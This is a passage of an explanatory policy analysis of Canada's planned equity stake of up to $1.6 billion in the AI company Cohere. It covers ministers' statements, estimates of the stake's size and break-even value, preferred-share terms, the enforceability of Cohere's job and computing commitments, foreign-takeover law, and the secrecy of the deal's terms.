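# Canada's Cohere investment as a model for building national AI champions

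## What Champagne said about Cohere and state-backed champions

On the evening of 2 November 2026 François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, gave an on-stage interview at the Canadian Club of Ottawa, a speakers' forum in the capital. Brian Platt of Bloomberg asked the questions. The federal budget was three days away and Champagne was touring to promote it, though he kept most of its contents to himself. Four days earlier the government had committed up to $1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models, in return for shares. Platt asked whether the government was looking to take stakes in more companies. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

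Champagne answered that Cohere is "a poster child of what you want to do", and noted that other countries had supported AI champions of their own. He said Canada had "done it before in strategic industry" to secure "a leading position". He expected the state to be "more involved" because "scale matters" in industries with strategic value, and said government needs "to be there to support them to build these global champion[s]". "I certainly believe that Cohere is one of them", he said.

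The wording comes from *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (Riehl, 2026), an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. Riehl quotes parts of Champagne's answer and paraphrases the rest, including the remark about other countries. He or she does not name those countries or the earlier Canadian industries that Champagne had in mind.

Champagne's argument is that some industries matter to the whole country and only large companies can compete in them, so a country that wants a large company of its own has to help it grow. He also called stakes in general-purpose technology companies "strategic". The term "general-purpose technology" supports part of this argument, because economists use it for things like electricity or the computer, which change how many other industries work. The importance of scale explains why Cohere needs a lot of money,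 but not why the money has to come from the state, and private investors were putting money into the same financing round.

### Cohere and the October deal

Aidan Gomez, now Cohere's chief executive, founded the company in Toronto in 2019 with two partners. He had co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments and makes no consumer chatbot. Its selling point, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, is that customers can run the models privately on their own infrastructure. A bank or ministry can then use AI on sensitive records without sending them to anyone else's servers. Cohere's partners include the bank RBC, the telecom company Bell, and the American technology companies Dell and Oracle, according to CP24's *Ottawa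 signs agreement with Toronto based artificial intelligence company* (2025). BetaKit's *Cohere’s new CFO on carving out space in a crowded AI market* reports that Gomez said in September 2025 that 85 to 90 percent of revenue came from abroad, down from 99 percent two years earlier.

On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would buy up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares, in stages, alongside private investors including the American chipmaker Nvidia, Bell and the German retail group Schwarz. Scott (2026) judges in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* that this is likely the largest equity investment Ottawa has ever made in a single private technology company.

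Champagne is finance minister in the government led by Carney, a former central banker. Evan Solomon, a former journalist who entered Parliament in 2025, is minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, and has usually been the one to explain the deal publicly. Mélanie Joly, the minister of industry, promised something similar a year before the deal.

### Stakes, champions and sovereignty

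An equity stake is part-ownership of a company through shares. The government gets nothing back from a grant, and from a loan it gets at most repayment with interest, if the borrower survives. Shares rise and fall in value with the company. If Cohere triples in value, the public stake roughly triples too, and if Cohere fails, the stake may be worth nothing. This is what Carney meant when he told Canadians that they would share in the company's success, though they would share in a failure on the same terms.

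The Canadian government often holds shares through a Crown corporation, a company that the state owns and runs at some distance from ministers. This distance is meant to let people with commercial training, rather than politicians, decide on price and terms. One such corporation, Canada Development Investment Corporation, negotiated the Cohere deal.

A national champion is a company that a government singles out for support so that it can compete worldwide from its home country. Joly spoke of a "Canadian" champion and Champagne of "global" ones, but they meant the same thing, since a national champion has to be both. In April 2026, Cohere announced a merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha and described the combined business as "anchored in" both Canada and Germany. However, The Canadian Press' *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026) reports that Carney said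 Cohere will stay Canadian under the October agreement.

Picking champions is one kind of industrial policy, which is government action meant to change which industries or companies grow in a country. Champagne had promoted a milder kind that same morning at the Canadian Club Toronto, a tax measure called the "productivity mega-deduction". He said that the budget was about "changing Canada's growth model", and that the deduction could help a local café buy a coffee machine and also help get an oil pipeline started, according to The Canadian Press' *Champagne gives a preview of what to expect in federal budget* (2026). A deduction lets businesses decide what to buy, whereas an equity stake requires the government to choose a company, and if it chooses badly, the loss is concentrated in that one identifiable company.

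Sovereign AI, the least clearly defined of these terms, broadly means AI that a country or organisation can run under its own control and law, but speakers differ on what has to be under control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the official release on the deal, emphasises where customers store their data, how it is used and who can access it. Soltys (2025) says the government's earlier efforts focused on who runs the data centres, with Canadian companies taking over hosting from American ones, and adds that keeping data in Canada does not by itself guarantee sovereignty over it. In the release, Carney goes further and speaks of the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms", which also covers the model and the company that makes it.

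Whether a stake makes sense depends on which meaning is chosen. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines controls its data no matter who owns the model's developer. If the worry is data, Ottawa could write rules on storage or just be a careful customer. Owning shares addresses a different worry, that the company might be sold or move away, or that its foreign owners might change the terms on which Canadians use its models.

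### What the headlines added

BetaKit's headline has Champagne calling Cohere "the" poster child for government investment, a trivial change from the quoted words, "a poster child of what you want to do". The phrase "what you want to do" describes an aim. On 2 November the deal was four days old and had produced no jobs, models or return to point to as a success. Champagne was recommending the kind of investment the government had just decided to make.

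Other headlines overstated how far the deal had progressed. Three days after the announcement, Trinh (2026) published *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, a title that treats the purchase as done. McLauchlan's (2026) title, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, omits "up to" before the amount. The official release describes a government "commitment" and a "planned" investment, with the later money dependent on stages. The imprecision began with Carney, who said at the announcement, "And now, Canada has a stake in it" (quoted in McLauchlan, 2026).

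Riehl writes that Champagne made clear the country is open to replicating the deal, which is a reasonable reading of "more involved" given the question Platt had asked. But Champagne did not name another company, a budget for further deals, or criteria for choosing candidates. He came closest to naming a source of money when he mentioned the planned $25-billion sovereign wealth fund, which will be state-owned and will buy into Canadian projects and companies. He said Canadians should be as proud of its investments as of the one in Cohere. That morning in Toronto, he had not directly answered a question about whether the budget would include more details about the fund.

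It is also unclear what a repeat would look like. When Solomon told BetaKit after the deal that more stakes would follow, he pointed to the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will buy into small and medium-sized companies. Scott notes that the Cohere commitment is three times the size of that entire fund. "More equity stakes" could mean ten modest holdings in young companies or one very large holding in a company like Cohere, which are different policies with different risks.

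### Joly's promise and who built Cohere

The idea was more than a year old by then. In September 2025, Joly said in her closing keynote at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion." Soltys reported that she gave as her reason that "we need economic growth" and that AI "is all about economic growth". Earlier at the conference, Gomez and Solomon had discussed on stage, among other things, how to build ten more Coheres.

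"We will build Cohere" is an odd description of a six-year-old company that private investors had already valued in the billions. Two Canadian venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led a US$500 million financing round in 2025 that valued the company at US$6.8 billion, according to Cohere's announcement. Nvidia and the investment arms of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Salesforce, all existing shareholders, also took part. The day before Gomez appeared at ALL IN, Cohere announced another US$100 million in funding at a valuation of US$7 billion.

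The federal government was already supporting Cohere before October 2026. In December 2024 it announced $240 million for computing capacity (Government of Canada, *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). In August 2025 Solomon and the procurement minister, Joël Lightbound, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company to look for uses of its technology across the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). State-linked investors also already owned part of the company. BDC, a Crown corporation that finances Canadian businesses, lists Cohere as a 2025 investment on its portfolio page (BDC, *Cohere*). PSP Investments, the Crown corporation that manages federal employees' pension money, was among the existing shareholders in the US$500 million round.

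By the time of the big commitment, Ottawa had helped pay for Cohere's computing and begun exploring how it might use the company, and two government-owned bodies held shares. Ottawa had not founded Cohere and was not the first to value it in the billions. I would describe the model other governments could copy as backing a company that private investors have already picked. That is much easier than creating one, but it works only where such a company exists. Champagne's wording fits this history better than Joly's because he spoke of being there "to support them" and left companies to do the building.

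### The months around the remark

The promise became written policy between Joly's keynote and Champagne's interview. On 4 June 2026 the government published an AI strategy with a plan to take stakes in the country's most promising AI companies to speed up the creation of "national champions", as Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026) reported. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* found that the document gave few details about how this would work. It also reported that the government had promised to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for the chosen companies, and noted that the United States had begun taking stakes in chipmakers and quantum computing companies. By July the government was considering leading AI investment rounds itself, according to *AI minister says Ottawa considering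 taking the lead on AI investment rounds* (Cole, 2026). The lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms that the others then accept, so this would be a much more active role than joining a round that someone else had priced.

Against that background, Champagne's answer to Platt contained little new policy, but it mattered because he is the finance minister. Joly and Solomon can argue for champions, but Champagne writes the budget. Days before tabling one, he told an audience in the capital that he expected the state to do more of this.

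In his next remarks on AI, in Halifax on 12 November, Champagne responded to falling AI stocks by telling reporters that markets always fluctuate and that Canada's safest bet was what AI depends on: "When you invest in foundational pieces like energy, you cannot be wrong". The Canadian Press' *Champagne says energy investments set the stage for Canada's future economic growth* (2026) reports his argument that demand will follow a strong energy base. This position is compatible with investing in Cohere, but the risks differ. Shares in Cohere pay off only if the company does well, while a power station can sell to whichever AI company is still in business in ten years, or to a steel mill.

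Solomon returned to the subject of stakes in a podcast interview that Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, introduced on 23 November. He presented them as part of a wider effort to keep AI companies from leaving, after Canada had lost the chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent to foreign buyers or a move to the United States. He said his job was to give such companies reasons to stay. Joly's aim was economic growth and Champagne's was scale, so Solomon's aim could lead to a different choice of company. A government worried about departures would look first at companies that American buyers are pursuing, which may be small firms with no prospect of becoming global champions.

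## How the Cohere investment is staged and priced

When news of the financing first came out in September 2026, the *Globe and Mail* reported that Cohere was in talks to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers at a valuation of US$20 billion, as McLauchlan recounts. By 29 October, when Carney announced the federal investment, the target had grown to as much as $7 billion (about US$5 billion), but the valuation had hardly changed.

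Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV), which negotiated for Ottawa, has declined to disclose the terms, according to *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026). The government has said only that it will invest up to $1.6 billion, in stages, and receive shares. It has not said how many instalments, or tranches, there will be, how large they are or when they fall due.

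The conditions are just as unclear. The Prime Minister's Office promises in its release "regular reporting on progress against the company's commitments", which include jobs and spending in Canada, but it does not state that a missed target would stop the next payment. Venture capital investors who spoke to Scott were still asking which milestones Cohere has to meet.

### The Series E and its first close

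Ottawa is buying shares in Cohere's Series E, a larger financing round. Private companies letter their major rounds in order. A round can have several closes, or dates when a batch of investors signs up, as Cohere's 2025 round did. Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close" of the Series E on 29 October 2026, and the company does not appear to have announced a later one by early December.

Schwarz Group leads the round. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) lists the Canadian government, Bullhound Capital and Bell Ventures, the investment arm of the telecom company Bell, as new investors. Inovia Capital, Nvidia and the oil company Saudi Aramco's fund, Prosperity7 Ventures, had invested before.

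Cohere would not tell reporters how much of the $7 billion it has secured. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close includes "most of it". If that means more than half, investors have committed more than $3.5 billion.

Only two of the individual amounts are public. Schwarz had pledged €500 million (about US$600 million, or $840 million) before the October announcement, and Ottawa has committed up to $1.6 billion. Unless Schwarz has since added to its pledge, the federal government is putting in almost twice as much as the lead investor. Ottawa's share would be about 23% of a full $7 billion round, or about 46% if no further investors came in and the total stayed near $3.5 billion.

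### Whether Ottawa has paid anything yet

Trinh treats the purchase as complete, and Scott wrote that the government had "cut the cheque". Neither gives an amount or a date of payment, and both seem to be describing the announcement.

The wording of the official release suggests otherwise, and on 2 November McIntyre was still calling the investment planned. Cohere spoke of funding commitments from the government, Nvidia and others, according to *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

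Ottawa may have paid a small first tranche in late October. Cohere counts the government among the investors in a round whose first close is complete, and investors normally hand over at least part of their money at a close, in return for shares. But investors also commonly sign at a close and pay later. On the public evidence, Ottawa has agreed to buy shares, but nobody has shown that it has paid for any. CDEV's annual accounts should eventually show whether it has.

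### How much of Cohere the money buys

The government has not disclosed the size of its stake, so every percentage here is an estimate. The main difficulty is that "valuation" can mean two things. A pre-money valuation is the value that investors and the company agree on before the new money arrives, and a post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. An investor's percentage is the sum invested divided by the post-money valuation.

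Cohere announced a target of "up to CAD $7 billion at a CAD $35.7 billion valuation" without specifying which kind it meant. The two readings give different stakes:

- If $35.7 billion is post-money, $1.6 billion buys about 4.5% (1.6 / 35.7).
- If it is pre-money and the round fills, the post-money value is $42.7 billion and the same sum buys about 3.7% (1.6 / 42.7).

The US-dollar figures make the post-money reading much more likely. Bloomberg, as Dina relays it, put the valuation at US$20.5 billion excluding the new money, and 财联社 attributes that point directly to Chadwick. Adding a full round of US$5 billion gives US$25.5 billion. Bloomberg converted Ottawa's $1.6 billion into US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about 1.40 Canadian dollars per US dollar. At that rate, US$25.5 billion is almost exactly $35.7 billion. The headline number therefore seems to include all $7 billion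 of new money, without which the company is worth about $28.7 billion.

Ottawa's share is therefore 4.5% only if Cohere raises the full round. If Cohere stops at $3.5 billion, its post-money value is $32.2 billion and Ottawa's $1.6 billion buys about 5.0%. Raising more would slightly reduce Ottawa's share but leave the company better funded.

All of this assumes that Ottawa pays the whole $1.6 billion and that every tranche buys shares at the October price. The second assumption could easily be wrong. If Ottawa pays half now and half at the market price after Cohere has doubled in value, the second $800 million buys only half as many shares as the first, and the total stake is about 3.4% before dilution from any other new shares. If the contract instead fixes the October price for later tranches, Ottawa gets the full 4.5% and, in this case, pays half the market price for the second tranche.

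A fixed price also creates a risk for taxpayers. Cohere could meet its targets on jobs and computing while its value falls, and Ottawa might then have to pay the October price for shares worth less. CDEV has not disclosed whether the government may refuse a tranche in that situation.

### The price compared with 2025

Thirteen months before the federal announcement, investors valued Cohere at about US$7 billion. *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, compares the equivalent $9.8 billion with $35.7 billion and calculates growth of 3.6 times. That overstates the rise because the later figure includes $7 billion in cash that the new investors are bringing. It is fairer to compare the old value with the new pre-money value, which gives a rise of about 2.9 times, from US$7 billion to US$20.5 billion.

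Even 2.9 may be somewhat high as a measure of the increase in value per share. Cohere bought the Czech cybersecurity startup Aisle in October and was completing its merger with Aleph Alpha. If it paid for either with new shares, part of the increase in Cohere's total value comes from adding other companies.

The price has roughly tripled since 2025, and revenue grew nearly as fast. Cohere reports that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running contracts, rose by more than 165% in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, to over 2.65 times its earlier level. Ottawa is therefore paying perhaps a tenth more per dollar of recurring revenue than investors paid in 2025. This comparison doesn't show that either price was right.

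Carney said that Ottawa was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors, and their presence is some evidence that the price is reasonable. The evidence would be stronger if more of them had only a financial interest. Schwarz was a major investor in Aleph Alpha, Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere's models run on, and Bell is a partner and customer of Cohere. Each can gain from Cohere's growth apart from any rise in the share price, so each might reasonably pay a little more than a purely financial investor would. Inovia and Bullhound are closer to being purely financial investors, but the amounts they invested are not public.

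### Federal bodies that already held shares

Three federal bodies invested at lower prices. The Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC) and the investment firm Nexxus Capital Management committed a combined US$100 million in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The report does not give the amount from each. At a US$7 billion valuation, US$100 million buys about 1.4% of the company. If the share price has followed the pre-money valuation, those shares are now worth about US$290 million on paper.

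PSP Investments had been a shareholder for longer and invested again in the August 2025 round, when, according to Cohere, investors wanted more shares than were on offer. The size of PSP's holding is not public. Any gain on it would go to a pension fund rather than the federal budget, so it makes little sense to add PSP's shares to Ottawa's 4.5%.

Export Development Canada, the Crown corporation that lends to and insures exporters, invested in Cohere's US$500 million Series D in 2024, Bloomberg and TechCrunch reported that July. Cohere did not name it among its investors in 2025, and Dina does not list it for the Series E, so it may not have bought more shares since.

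BDC's purchase gives a rough idea of what waiting cost Ottawa. If Ottawa had invested its US$1.14 billion in Cohere at a pre-money value of US$7 billion, it would have received about 14% of the company. But Cohere was smaller and less proven then, and a government that waits for private investors to pick the winner must pay the price they set.

### What taxpayers need in order to gain

Ottawa's 4.5% stake will shrink whenever Cohere issues new shares to other investors, an effect called dilution. If the Series E is fully subscribed, its new investors will own $7 billion of a $35.7 billion company, and each existing shareholder's percentage will fall by about a fifth. The 1.4% that BDC and Nexxus bought, for example, will fall to roughly 1.1%.

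If later rounds also dilute Ottawa's stake by a fifth, from 4.5% to 3.6%, Cohere would have to be worth about $44.6 billion (35.7 / 0.8) for the stake to be worth $1.6 billion again.

Ottawa breaks even when a Cohere share is worth what Ottawa paid for it, so Cohere need not create $8.9 billion of new value for taxpayers to recover their money. If Cohere sells new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged company at the October share price, the buyers pay $8.9 billion, and that cash raises the company's value from $35.7 billion to $44.6 billion. Ottawa then owns a smaller part of a more valuable company and has lost nothing. Dilution hurts an earlier investor when the company sells new shares below the price that investor paid, or spends the money badly.

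Getting $1.6 billion back after many years would still be a poor result, since the government could have used the money elsewhere or borrowed less. The value that Cohere has to reach for a given return is:

exit value = entry value × (1 + r)^t / (1 − d)

Here r is the yearly return sought, t is the number of years Ottawa holds the shares, and d is the fraction of its stake lost to dilution. For a return of 10% a year over seven years with dilution of one fifth, the investment has to grow by a factor of 1.1^7, or about 1.95. Cohere would therefore have to be worth 35.7 × 1.95 / 0.8, or about $87 billion, and Ottawa's remaining 3.6% would be worth about $3.1 billion.

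The table gives the value, in billions of dollars, that Cohere would need after seven years. The last column assumes two more rounds, each as dilutive as the Series E, which together would reduce Ottawa's percentage stake by 36%.

| Yearly return sought | One more such round (d = 0.20) | Two more such rounds (d = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| 5% | 62.8 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 87.0 | 108.7 |
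| 15% | 118.7 | 148.4 |

Paying in stages makes the target easier to reach, because money invested later has fewer years over which it must earn a return. If Ottawa paid half in October 2026 and half two years later at the same share price, the $87 billion in the worked case would fall to about $79 billion.

These calculations include only the value of the shares and leave out taxes, jobs and whatever value Canada places on having the company at home. They also assume that Ottawa can sell them. Because Cohere is private, the government would have to wait for a stock market listing, a takeover or another investor willing to buy its shares.

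### How preferred shares would change the result

The arithmetic so far treats Ottawa's shares as ordinary shares, which all pay the same amount per share. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which often carry a liquidation preference. This gives holders a set sum before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold or closes down. The most common version returns the original investment once, or lets the holder convert to ordinary shares if that would pay more. Ottawa has not disclosed which kind of shares it is getting.

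The difference is large if Cohere does badly. If the round fills and a buyer then acquires all of Cohere for $10 billion, Ottawa's 4.5% would bring in about $450 million with ordinary shares, a loss of more than $1 billion. With the usual liquidation preference, Ottawa would recover its full $1.6 billion, provided that no other investor is paid first. The Series E investors would be owed $7 billion in total. Cohere raised about $1.9 billion more in its 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds, according to 智东西's figures, so $10 billion would repay all these investors even if the earlier ones have the same right.

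A sale at $5 billion would not repay all these investors in full. If they rank equally, each would get about 56 cents on the dollar, and Ottawa would recover about $900 million, compared with roughly $220 million with ordinary shares.

This protection lowers the minimum sale price at which taxpayers get their money back from $35.7 billion to about $9 billion. Between those two prices, Ottawa would receive exactly $1.6 billion. It would convert its shares and benefit from the gain only above $35.7 billion. Participating preferred shares, which are rarer, give the holder the original sum and then also a percentage of what is left. If the whole Series E had that right, a $50 billion sale would bring Ottawa about $3.5 billion instead of $2.2 billion.

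Later investors can weaken Ottawa's protection by demanding to be paid first. If Cohere raised another $8.9 billion on those terms, a buyer would have to pay nearly $18 billion before Ottawa was sure of its full $1.6 billion. A stock market listing normally removes the preference altogether, because preferred shares usually convert to ordinary ones. Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, and a listing fits that promise better than a sale to a foreign buyer would. If Cohere lists and its shares then fall, Ottawa loses money on the same terms as any other shareholder.

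Preferences also affect what the $35.7 billion valuation means. A headline valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, including those of founders and employees, which may carry no protection. If the Series E shares are better protected than the rest, the company is worth less than $35.7 billion, and part of the price Ottawa is paying is for that protection.

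## What control the stake gives Ottawa, and the conflicts it creates

A shareholder with 4.5% of the votes has very little control. Under federal company law, and Ontario's is similar, a merger or a move to another jurisdiction needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and shareholders need 5% of the voting shares to make the directors call a meeting. If the Series E fills, Ottawa will fall slightly short of that 5%. Any real control over Cohere has to come from the contract, and the only public part of it is a list of five promises.

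### Cohere's five commitments

The Prime Minister of Canada published the list with the announcement. Cohere will:

- create at least 1,000 new "high-paying" technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- by the same year, "commit" $1.7 billion or more to "additional" computing infrastructure in the country;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates;
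- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Jobs are easy to count once both sides agree on a starting headcount and what counts as a new job, but the release gives neither. An auditor could compare the Canadian payroll on the day of signing with the payroll at the end of 2030, and check what the new employees do and earn. Without these terms, Cohere could report 1,000 hires even if 600 other people left. It could also count the staff of companies it buys. *Quebec to explore using Cohere’s AI tools in public service* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Cohere recently bought the Montreal startup Reliant AI. Such a purchase adds people to Cohere's payroll without creating jobs in Canada, because those people already worked in the country.

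The strength of the computing promise depends on what "commit" and "additional" mean. A company can commit money by signing a ten-year lease and spend most of it after 2030, so invoices and installed chips would be better evidence of spending than signed contracts. "Additional" needs a baseline because Cohere had already promised to build data centres in Canada. It undertook to develop that commitment in a 2025 memorandum with Ottawa, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Trinh also reports a larger Cohere plan, worth $4 billion for research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. That plan covers more kinds of spending over a longer period than the computing promise, and it is not among Cohere's promises to Ottawa.

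Cohere could also spend the full $1.7 billion in Canada without adding any Canadian-run computing. It has already used a foreign operator for a project that Ottawa subsidised, a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. CoreWeave, an American company, builds and runs the centre, and Cohere is the main tenant, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's public statement on the project, *Strategic Response Fund*. Nothing in the published commitment prevents Cohere from doing so again.

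Anyone can check Cohere's incorporation in a public registry. Its headquarters is harder to verify, since a company can keep a head office in Toronto while its senior managers, researchers and patents move elsewhere. Tracking where those are would be a better test. More importantly, the published promise does not rule out a sale. An American company could buy every share of Cohere and keep it as a Canadian-incorporated subsidiary with a Toronto head office.

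The last two commitments have no numbers. Cohere already works with Mila, a Montreal AI institute, on its models' French, so it could arguably meet the research promise by carrying on as before. Ottawa could instead ask for a set yearly sum and number of student placements. The promise to "keep working with" the safety institute could be met with as little as a quarterly phone call. More useful measures would be how many models the institute's staff can test before release and whether they may publish what they find.

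### How a minority owner can enforce promises

Investors with a small stake in a company have several standard ways to protect themselves. The table lists the main ones and what Ottawa has disclosed about each.

| Tool | How it works | Is it in the Cohere deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld tranche | The investor refuses the next payment if the company misses a target | Ottawa will pay in stages, but has not said whether it may refuse a payment |
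| Progress reports | The company reports regularly on its promises | Yes, but Ottawa has not said whether it will publish them |
| Board seat | The investor nominates a director | Not disclosed |
| Contractual veto | The company needs the investor's consent for named decisions, such as a sale | Not disclosed |
| Golden share | One special share carries a veto, whatever percentage the holder owns | Not disclosed |
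| Buy-back or repayment clause | The company must repurchase the shares or return money if it breaks a promise | Not disclosed |

A board seat would be normal for an investment of this size. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that Patrick Pichette, a partner at Inovia, joined Cohere's board as part of the US$500 million round in 2025. Ottawa's commitment is more than twice the size of that round. But a seat would give Ottawa only limited control. Canadian law requires directors to act in the best interests of the corporation, so a director nominated by Ottawa could not simply vote as a minister wished. The main benefit would be information, because directors see the accounts and hear early about a possible sale.

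A veto over a sale would be stronger if Ottawa held it alone. Venture investors often share one, so that a sale needs approval from the holders of a majority of the preferred shares issued in a round. Ottawa would hold less than half of the Series E shares even if the round stopped at $3.5 billion, so the other investors could outvote it. A shared veto would therefore not protect a Canadian headquarters if they wanted to sell.

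Buy-back clauses tend to fail when the company is in trouble, because Canadian company law bars a corporation from buying back its shares if it would then be unable to pay its debts. Cohere could afford to repay Ottawa if it moved its research to California while financially healthy, but not if it had broken its jobs promise because it was running out of money.

### Why staged payments lose their force

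The government says that paying in stages will hold Cohere accountable, but Ottawa can withhold only money it has not yet paid. The payment schedule is secret. If Ottawa paid $400 million every October from 2026 to 2029, for example, it could still withhold $800 million after the second payment but nothing after the fourth. It would have paid in full before anyone could tell whether Cohere had kept its promises, since the jobs and computing are not due until 2030 and the commitment to keep the headquarters in Canada has no published end date.

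Ottawa could avoid some of this by attaching interim targets to each payment and holding back the last one until after a final count. Even then, withholding a payment would be a weaker threat than the amount suggests, because Ottawa is buying shares. Cohere would keep any shares Ottawa didn't pay for and could offer them to other investors. If they would pay the same price, Cohere would lose little more than time.

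If the contract fixes the October price for later payments and Cohere doubles in value, cancelling a payment would benefit Cohere. The $400 million would have bought shares now worth about $800 million, which Cohere could instead sell to another investor at full price. The threat to cancel works best when Cohere is short of cash and has no other source of funding, but cancelling then could ruin the company and the value of the shares Ottawa already owns.

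Another option would be a penalty in shares. If Cohere missed a target, Ottawa would receive, say, 10% more shares for free. Those shares would be worth about $160 million at the October price, and the cost would fall on Cohere's other owners. The penalty would still work after the last payment and would not take cash out of the company. It is not known whether the contract has such a clause.

### What Ottawa could do about a foreign buyer

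Ottawa can stop a foreign takeover without owning shares. Under the Investment Canada Act, a foreign company needs federal approval to take control of a large Canadian business, and the responsible minister may give it only if the deal is likely to be of "net benefit" to Canada. For private buyers from countries that have a trade agreement with Canada, the review threshold was a little over $2 billion in 2025, far below any likely price for Cohere. The cabinet can also block or undo foreign investments that would injure national security, including purchases of minority stakes.

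Foreign buyers usually win approval by giving undertakings, which are binding promises about things like jobs and investment. The best-known dispute over undertakings began after US Steel bought the Hamilton steelmaker Stelco in 2007. US Steel gave 31 of them, including promises on production and employment, then idled most of its Canadian operations when demand collapsed in the financial crisis. In 2009 the government sued US Steel in the first such case under the Act, seeking fines of $10,000 a day for each broken undertaking.

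US Steel blamed the recession and challenged the penalties as unconstitutional. It lost the challenge, but in 2011 the government settled for new promises to keep operating and invest another $50 million in Canada. US Steel permanently ended steelmaking in Hamilton at the end of 2013, and its Canadian subsidiary sought protection from creditors the following year. The promises had been specific and the law was on the government's side, yet enforcement took more than two years and didn't save the steelmaking. A fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, is cheap compared with running a steel mill at a loss. Parliament has since raised the maximum to $25,000 a day.

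The Act also leaves gaps that matter more for an AI company than for a steel mill. It regulates foreign investors, so it would not stop an independent Cohere from slowly moving its work to the United States. Buying less than a third of a company's voting shares does not normally count as taking control, so such a purchase would be subject only to the national security review. Large technology companies have also found ways to get what they want from AI startups without buying them. *Cohere is “not for sale,” Gomez says* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes multibillion-dollar deals in which Amazon hired away founders of Adept and Covariant, and Google did the same with Character AI. The Act probably would not cover a deal that consisted only of hiring people and licensing their technology.

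A contractual veto could cover such cases, for example by requiring Ottawa's consent before Cohere moves its research abroad or licenses its models exclusively to another company. If the deal includes one, the stake gives Ottawa a power that the law does not already provide. Gomez said in June 2025 that Cohere was not entertaining offers and that "Acquisition is failure", but his view would not bind the company under another chief executive.

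The stake also complicates any takeover review. If a foreign company offered $80 billion for Cohere, a 4.5% holding would bring in $3.6 billion, more than double what Ottawa invested. The government would then be judging whether the deal was good for Canada while standing to make $2 billion by approving it.

### The dispute over secrecy

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI and digital government, put most of these questions to the government after the announcement. She asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have in its direction, what would keep its technology and operations in Canada, and what would happen if Cohere were sold or missed its commitments. McIntyre reports that another Conservative MP, Adam Chambers, welcomed Cohere's growth but was withholding judgment on the deal until Ottawa released more information. Venture capitalists also asked Scott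 which control mechanisms the government was getting.

CDEV declined to disclose the terms. On 23 November Soltys published an interview in which he asked Solomon how much Canadians can expect to know about the government's growing technology portfolio. As of early December, Ottawa still does not appear to have published the size of the stake, its voting rights or the penalty for a broken promise.

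The public has two slower ways to learn some of this. CDEV accepts access to information requests and publishes annual and interim reports, according to its *Get to know our plans and progress*. It released its 2025 annual report on 1 May 2026, so a report covering the Cohere deal would come in spring 2027 on the same schedule. But accounts may show what Ottawa paid and not what it can veto, and the access law lets federal bodies withhold confidential business information.

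Through an earlier request, The Logic obtained a memo showing that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic spy agency, had a contract with Cohere. The agency had blacked out parts of the memo, and its spokesperson declined to discuss its contracts, citing national security.

Some secrecy about the Cohere investment is reasonable. Future customers and competitors could use details of Cohere's costs or product plans, and CDEV may not want the next company to know its best offer. But publishing Ottawa's percentage, or any veto over moving the headquarters, seems unlikely to hurt Cohere's business. A veto works better when potential buyers know about it. Publishing the penalties would also make it harder for a later government to quietly waive them.

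### Owner, funder, customer and regulator

Lucy Hargreaves, co-founder and chief executive of Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry, objects to the number of roles Ottawa now has. She warns that the government is becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the firms it backs. She does not oppose an ambitious AI policy. In June, she discussed whether the government's strategy was ambitious enough on the Law Bytes Podcast (2026), in an episode about the need for Canada to build AI as well as use it.

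Ottawa is an owner through both CDEV and the federal bodies that bought shares earlier. Its other roles are better documented.

#### The computing subsidy

The federal government moved unusually quickly on its main subsidy to Cohere, announcing $240 million on 6 December 2024, the day after it released its computing strategy (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). It finalised the award in March 2025 and described Cohere as the first recipient under a programme worth up to $700 million (Government of Canada, 2025). The award is about a third of that budget. It covers up to a third of a $725 million project to give Cohere computing capacity at a new Canadian data centre.

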